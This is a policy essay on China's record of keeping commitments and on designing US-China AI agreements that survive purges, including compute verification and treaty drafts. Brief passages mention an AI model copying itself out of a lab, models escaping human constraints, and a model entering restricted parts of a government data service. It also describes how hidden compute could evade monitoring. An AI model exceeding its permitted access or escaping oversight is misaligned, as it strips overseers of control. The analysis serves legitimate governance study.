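China has kept the moratorium as far as the monitoring network can confidently measure, with no test above about 500 tonnes. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether it has conducted smaller tests. The suspected test took place three years before Xi began removing the Rocket Force's leaders, so the purges cannot explain it. The moratorium has lasted through the rule of Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi.

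### No first use and a larger arsenal

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has repeated this promise ever since. It has also promised never to use or threaten to use them against states without nuclear weapons. The United States has not made an unconditional no-first-use promise.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly in the meantime. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in February 2026 that the stockpile had risen from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030, according to Newsday. The growth may have been slower than Rubio's figures imply, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2020 that China had about 320 warheads.

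The build-up does not break China's no-first-use promise, which limits when it may use nuclear weapons, not how many it may own. China has also said that it keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires, but almost any number could fit that description. The concern is that a larger force would make a change of policy easier. A state with a few hundred warheads would probably not strike the United States first even without such a promise, because it would face devastating retaliation. With more than 1,000 warheads, early-warning satellites and missiles ready to launch, China would have more options. Cohen and Atwood report in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push* that American intelligence officials are debating whether China's nuclear strategy has already shifted.

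For more than 60 years, China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But since its border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, it has not fought a war that would have tempted it to break the promise, so its record is weak evidence of what Xi would do if he were losing a war over Taiwan. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that Beijing refuses to discuss the size of its stockpile, which leaves outsiders little to go on besides the promise itself. The purge of the Rocket Force has not changed the promise's official wording.

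### Xi's words on the Spratly Islands

Xi made his least successful promise at the same news conference as the hacking pledge. China had spent two years piling sand onto reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands. Xi said that the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization".

China nevertheless put weapons there. By the end of 2016 commercial satellite images showed gun emplacements, and in 2018 American officials said that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on its three largest outposts. In 2022 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral John Aquilino, said those three were fully militarised. China replied that any country may put defensive equipment on its own territory, and it blamed American naval patrols for militarising the area.

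Xi's September 2015 statement that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands can be defended on its wording. It described China's intention at the time without promising anything about later years, and it did not define militarisation. Obama did not present it as an agreement either. He said that he had conveyed his concerns and that American ships and aircraft would keep operating wherever international law allowed. Most foreign governments nevertheless took the statement as a promise, and China's failure to keep it has made them warier of Xi's later assurances.

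A change of leader cannot explain this, because Xi has ruled throughout. Nor can ignorance on his part. Xi might not have known every construction plan in 2015, but newspapers around the world printed photographs of the bases for years afterwards, and construction continued.

### Talks that China broke off

China has closed its military channels to Washington far more openly than it has broken any of these promises. Three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between regional commanders, an annual meeting on defence policy and regular meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on migration, crime, drugs and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

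Six months after the cancellations, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Chinese defence minister refused a telephone call from his American counterpart. Xi agreed to restore military contacts when he met Biden in November 2023, and all three cancelled channels were working again by September 2024.

By then China had broken off another set of talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, for the first time in five years according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. On 17 July 2024 the foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would "hold off" on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*).

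Taiwan may not have been the only reason. The question Lin was answering mentioned American complaints that China had declined a second round and had not responded seriously to American suggestions. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, also pointed to the disappointing results of earlier talks. Daniel Rice, a specialist on Chinese military strategy quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought Beijing wanted to avoid any agreement that would limit its build-up. If he is right, the arms sales gave China a convenient moment to stop talks it valued little.

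Washington has also used contact with China to reward and punish it. It suspended high-level military exchanges after the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to China over the balloon.

These closures differ from the losses that purges cause.

| | Closure over Taiwan | Loss through purges |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Beijing announces it and gives a reason | Contacts disappear and foreigners have to guess why |
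| Extent | A whole channel stops at once | Senior meetings thin out, while lower-level routines mostly continue |
| Remedy | The two leaders can agree to reopen it | Xi has to appoint new officers, who then need time to learn the job |

So far, China's closures of defence channels have done more damage than its purges of generals. Its regular defence talks with the United States stopped for well over a year after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, whereas in 2025, after many top generals had been purged, the two countries' defence ministers still spoke and met. Purges could do more harm in the long run because a summit cannot repair the damage. They can also make closures more likely, since a frightened officer is unlikely to argue for keeping a channel open when his leaders are angry about Taiwan.

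Beijing may suspend talks again, including the new dialogue on AI, if Trump approves an arms package for Taiwan that Reuters valued at $14 billion. In May 2026 he said he was holding the package back and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

### What the promises that held have in common

The promises China has kept suited its interests and were precisely worded. A breach of its promise not to conduct large nuclear tests would also have been easy to detect.

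| Promise | Outcome | Reason to keep it | Chance of detecting a breach | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large nuclear tests | Kept | Rivals also stopped | Very high | Precise |
| No small nuclear tests | Disputed | Weaker, as new warheads need data | Low | Precise |
| No first use | Kept, never severely tested | Fits a smaller arsenal | Certain, but too late | Precise |
| No commercial hacking | Partly kept, then broken by American and British accounts | Fear of sanctions | Moderate and slow | Depends on the thief's purpose |
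| No militarisation of the Spratlys | Not kept | Slight | Very high | Vague |

Regular military talks do not fit the table well, because anyone can see at once when they stop. China has treated them as a favour it may withdraw, and has withdrawn them to punish Washington.

The Spratly case shows that visibility is not enough to make China keep a promise. Satellites recorded every stage of the building, but China carried on because the bases were worth more to it than avoiding criticism. Precise wording is not enough either. The test ban forbids a five-ton explosion as clearly as a five-megaton one, but only the larger one is sure to be noticed. There are too few cases to tell how much each of the three features contributes, especially since they usually appear together.

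These results cast doubt on the idea that Xi's personal word is the strongest guarantee China can offer. The two promises with the best records date from 1964 and 1996, before he took power, while he made the two with the worst records himself, in front of the world's press. Both breaches can be explained without a purge.

In 2015 Xi made promises about hacking and about reefs in the South China Sea, but the consequences of breaking them differed. Obama had sanctions ready over hacking, and China at least made its hacking harder to see. Over the reefs, he offered only continued naval patrols, and China openly put weapons on the reefs.

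## Can an AI agreement be built to outlast a purge?

China's record suggests that its promises last when they suit its interests, are precise and are easy to check. Negotiators can do little about China's interests and cannot stop Xi from purging officials, but they can choose what an agreement requires of China, how many officials must carry it out, and how anyone would find out if compliance stopped.

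### What six kinds of promise demand

A statement of principle, such as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, needs little more than a leader's assent. An incident channel needs officials who can recognise a dangerous event, are willing to report it and know whom to call. Under a rule requiring notice of large training runs, a company tells its government how much computing power it is about to use, and the government tells the other side. Shared safety tests require scientists in two countries to measure the same danger in the same way. A limit on computing power caps the size of a training run, or the number of chips anyone may hold without supervision. On-site inspection allows foreign inspectors into the buildings where the chips are kept.

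The table rates how badly elite turmoil could damage each promise. The ratings are judgements based on the Soviet, Iraqi, Libyan and Chinese cases, and someone else could reasonably rate several promises one step higher or lower.

| Commitment | Removed people | One-man decisions | Divided agencies | Bad information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Low: nobody has a task | Medium: the leader can reinterpret it | Low: nobody has a task | High: no report would reveal a breach |
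| Incident channel | High: needs experienced staff | High: he may insist on approving each warning | High: regulators and the army hold different facts | High: somebody has to confess |
| Notice of training runs | Low: a new clerk can file the form | Medium: he can stop the notices, but the other side would notice | Medium: the army may not file | Medium: power and chip records can expose gaps |
| Shared safety tests | High: rests on scientists who know each other | Medium: he can end them in any quarrel | Low: mostly civilian | Medium: outsiders can retest only published models |
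| Limits on computing power | Low: the chips stay when officials go | High: he could gain a lot from a secret breach | Medium: military sites are separate | Low for big sites, high for small ones |
| On-site inspection | Medium: new escorts need training | High: one order shuts the gate | High: access can expose who watches whom | Low: inspectors see for themselves |

A more demanding promise can be less fragile. A cap on chips would demand far more of China than a hotline would, but it depends much less on whether a particular official keeps his job.

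The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September is the most exposed of the six, partly because they have published no rules for it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

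### Offices, laws and drills

The United States relied on one man, Zhang Youxia, as its best contact in the Chinese army, and lost that contact when he fell from power. A named office with deputies spreads that risk. If each official has a 30 per cent chance of losing his post in a given year, and the removals are independent, the chance that an office loses all three of its trained people that year is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

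In China, investigators often move from one official to the people who worked with him, so one purge makes others in the same office more likely. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that they clear out the whole office, adding deputies inside it cannot bring the annual risk of losing them all below 10 per cent. It would be safer to draw the deputies from different bodies, such as the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the foreign ministry, and to avoid people who owe their careers to the same patron.

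Deputies are useful only if they can act without asking Xi. The two governments could agree on a list of events, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, that the office must report within a day. An official who reported one could then say he was following the list. Without the list, he has to decide for himself to embarrass China in front of a rival, and after three years of purges he will probably wait for instructions.

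A new official can learn from a published text what commitments he has inherited. The Leap Day deal with North Korea had no agreed text, so Pyongyang could say it had never promised to stop satellite launches. A single text in both sides' languages would make such a denial harder and let a Chinese officer read the rule for himself. But governments often prefer vague wording, and no army will publish its targeting procedures. A confidential annex, with a signed copy in each capital, would at least still exist after its negotiators were gone.

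Writing a foreign promise into domestic law makes it part of officials' ordinary work, so they can carry it out without defending the colleague who negotiated it. China did this with chemical weapons in 1995, when it issued regulations on controlled chemicals before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. An office in the industry ministry has since hosted hundreds of international inspections. The industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, disappeared from public view at the end of 2024, and there has been no public sign that the inspections stopped.

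The law would be a weaker protection for promises about military AI, because the army answers to the Party and the legislature has never refused Xi anything important. A statute would give more protection in the United States, because a new president can cancel an executive order immediately but needs Congress to repeal a law.

Drills keep a hotline working between crises. Washington and Moscow opened a direct teletype line in 1963 and tested it every hour, and it stayed in service when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the next year. A weekly test between Washington and Beijing would train new staff as they arrived, and the Americans would learn from a missed test within days that something had happened to the office. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, make a similar case for a habit of talking. Drills cannot make a leader answer in a real crisis, and China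 has refused calls when angry.

The two governments can also begin with reciprocal steps that are easy to reverse. Each might give notice of one training run, wait for the other to do the same, and then give notice of the next. If a purge interrupts the exchange, the other side has lost only one notice and can stop. This keeps the gain from cheating small, so in the repeated game described earlier the deal can hold even when the relationship is less likely to continue. But a government can also abandon such steps easily, and some steps cannot be reversed. A government that reveals a weakness in its models, for example, cannot take the information back.

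### What can outsiders see without asking?

None of these arrangements would help if officials lied, so researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on what officials say. Most proposals focus on chips, because large collections of them are hard to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what size a hidden data centre becomes impossible to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A classifier that Joshua Clymer trained on satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below.

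A hidden site could break some, but not all, of the proposed limits on the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run. The table assumes that each H100 runs at about 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips at the site | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
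| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, hard to disguise | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to check from space, but it would permit models trained with up to about 100 times as much computing power as the EU's "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵. A ban above 10²⁴ would catch far more, but a government could break it in less than a year with one shipping container of chips. Either limit would weaken over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

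Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying hard to hide even one of the larger sites, with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, might succeed. They also warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because small data centres are hard to tell from ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. The records also don't show what the power was used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that AI training looks much like climate simulation or financial modelling on a meter, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. In China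 the records belong to state companies, so Washington would need Beijing's permission to read them.

Inspectors could count new chips by tracking each one from the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory they need. Of 20.2 million existing chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Sales records do not show how a chip is used, and they miss smuggled chips. Counting the chips that China makes for itself would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

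### Machines that watch other machines

To learn what the chips are doing, a verifier has to install equipment or get records from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks.

| Layer | What it offers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The fullest record of what a chip ran | Chips with a hidden flaw or from an untrusted maker |
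| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that analysts can compare with the declared work | Clusters that nobody declared |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | A check on whether the declared work adds up to the total | Programs written to imitate permitted work |
| Whistleblowers | Knowledge of hidden sites | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | People who lie well |
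| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no consent | Whatever the agencies fail to collect, and much that they cannot show others |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually trust these layers in combination. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but the researchers expect states to be able to evade the chip, network and sensor layers until much more research is done. In China, fear of the ruler weakens the layers that could start soon, since an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors would have Zhang Youxia's case in mind.

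Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put secure tracking features on chips at least two years away. Until then, tracking chips would depend on physical inspections, which governments would have to agree to.

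Some researchers are trying to avoid the need for trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's traffic and keeps a record for both sides to check later. It does not address undeclared clusters.

A meter gives the same reading whoever runs the ministry, which is its main advantage during a purge. But it stays in China only because Xi allows it. If he had the equipment removed, Washington would know within hours but would still have to decide what to do. Koopmanschap and Barten's study does not address that decision.

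### The MIRI draft and the five-day deadline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has written the most detailed draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to move them into a monitored building. The rule covers small sites that satellites miss, and the 16 chips a person could still keep elsewhere would need about five years to reach the training limit.

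Much of the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suits a country with unstable elites. Its chip rules need little judgement from local officials. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft would have the chips switched off, which is much easier to check than what they are computing. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the other members could try to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

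Other parts would be fragile. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent and approve short-notice inspections. Going by MIRI's summary, this seems to let either government block an inspection of its own sites, and Xi would make that decision for China. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any run above 10²² operations. A Chinese inspector who feared blame might refuse every run or refer each one to Beijing.

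The deadline for answering questions is a greater danger. The draft would give a government five days to respond when another member raised a concern. It would also allow members, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against a state if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Beijing took seven months to explain what had happened to He Weidong. If the official who handled such questions disappeared in the same way, the silence could look like concealment. The draft would be safer if it required a call to a second office after a missed deadline, and then a call between the leaders.

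MIRI offers its treaty text as an illustration. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book, states that its drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the treaty all at once. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and give notice of major training runs, and only then agree to limits that inspectors can verify. This order makes sense for building trust, but it puts the promises most exposed to purges first.

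### *A Narrow Path* in China

Another plan, *A Narrow Path* from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year halt to the most powerful AI, with national regulators that license large training runs and can shut projects down. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and ban those above 10²⁷.

One entry in a policy contest tested the plan against the incentives that officials and companies face in China and concluded that the plan would probably struggle there. The plan calls for regulators who are independent of politicians, but in China regulators answer to the Party. A regulator might approve one under-reported training run to please a company and its local backers, then another, until the breach was large.

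Local governments are another weak point. During the 2013–2017 air-pollution campaign, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that regards an AI company as its champion would have similar reasons to delay inspectors.

Companies might also evade the rules. In one scenario, a laboratory uses grey-market chips to train several models just below the limit, passes an audit based on its own paperwork, and then merges the models into a much stronger one. The last risk is that Xi or a successor complies only while China needs foreign chips and stops once it can make its own.

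The test leaves open the possibility of a workable treaty, and suggests aiming for competent regulators instead of independent ones. Its example is China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work beside Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries. It also suggests using central inspection teams and companies' internal Party committees.

These remedies depend on officials whom Xi could purge, a problem that the test does not cover. But local officials stopped hiding pollution because they feared Beijing, and the same fear might lead them to report an AI company's training runs. Only monitoring that foreigners control would catch breaches that Beijing itself wanted.

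### The Party's own fear of losing control

Some supporters of a deal think it would need little enforcement because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party's rule whether it was built in Hangzhou or California, so Beijing would gain nothing by secretly building one. A purge would not change this, because the next set of officials would have the same interest.

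The best new evidence is an essay published under the name Qing Yuan on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even endanger human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

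Senior leaders have made milder versions of the same point. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several, including Xi's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control" and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning against reckless competition between countries.

The essay is weaker evidence for a deal than it first appears. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language on human survival in a publication of such standing. Even so, the essay may express only the opinion of *Qiushi* itself, without signalling any shift in policy. Qing Yuan asks for room for industry to experiment, objects to export controls, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disease monitoring, but does not call for slower development. The essay supports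 the claim that the Party worries about losing control, but not that it would accept a limit.

The logic also depends on a condition, as an example shows. Suppose a government gains 6 units by racing to superintelligence if all goes well and loses 100 in a catastrophe. If it races alone and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100, or −4.6, so stopping is better even if nobody monitors it.

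If its rival is racing, the same government faces most of the danger whatever it does. Staying out leaves a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected payoff of −10. Joining in might raise the chance to 12 per cent, but the expected payoff would be 0.88 × 6 − 0.12 × 100, or about −6.7, which is better than −10. Each government therefore does what it believes the other is doing, whether that is stopping or racing.

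The argument also works only if leaders think the danger is large. In the example, racing alone is the better choice whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 6 per cent. The argument would not apply to every kind of promise. A government that fears a runaway system might still hide an accident or let its drones choose targets. A ruler who distrusts his generals might welcome weapons that need fewer of them.

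### Racing, suspicion and slow governments

Leaders in both countries do not act as if they think the danger is that large. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine efforts with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Chinese companies are racing too. Jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suspects that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, many of them may see the catastrophe as remote.

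American companies have shown some willingness to slow down. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced slower development in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), although Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes strong joint action very difficult. Trump's position has also moved a little. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

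Fear of cheating could defeat a deal even if neither government wanted to race. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. In the example above, a government that is only half convinced the other has stopped may decide to race. Purges feed such doubts because, when an official disappears without explanation, it is safest for foreign analysts to assume the worst. Chinese analysts face a similar problem when an American president changes his mind. Satellites and chip records can ease this suspicion about large sites, but nothing available today can do so for small ones.

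The last problem is speed. Qing Yuan complains that talks on a single global technical standard often take years. In 2026, the essay reports, flaws in widely used open models hurt companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting disclosure rules delayed the response. Democracies can be slow too. An OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian Medicare data service in June, and Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had learned of it only in September. If a warning between rivals took three months, as this one did between allies, it would be of little use if the model were still spreading.

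To speed up rule changes, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a training limit in an emergency. The change would last up to 30 days before the governments had to approve it. That would work only if officials in Beijing obeyed an order from an international body before they had heard from Xi.

Building meters into chips would take even longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years to get enough of them into use. If the companies started now, the meters would become widespread sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the Party will have chosen its leaders again in 2027 and probably in 2032. By contrast, the satellites are already in orbit, and the two governments could staff the incident line and begin testing it within weeks.
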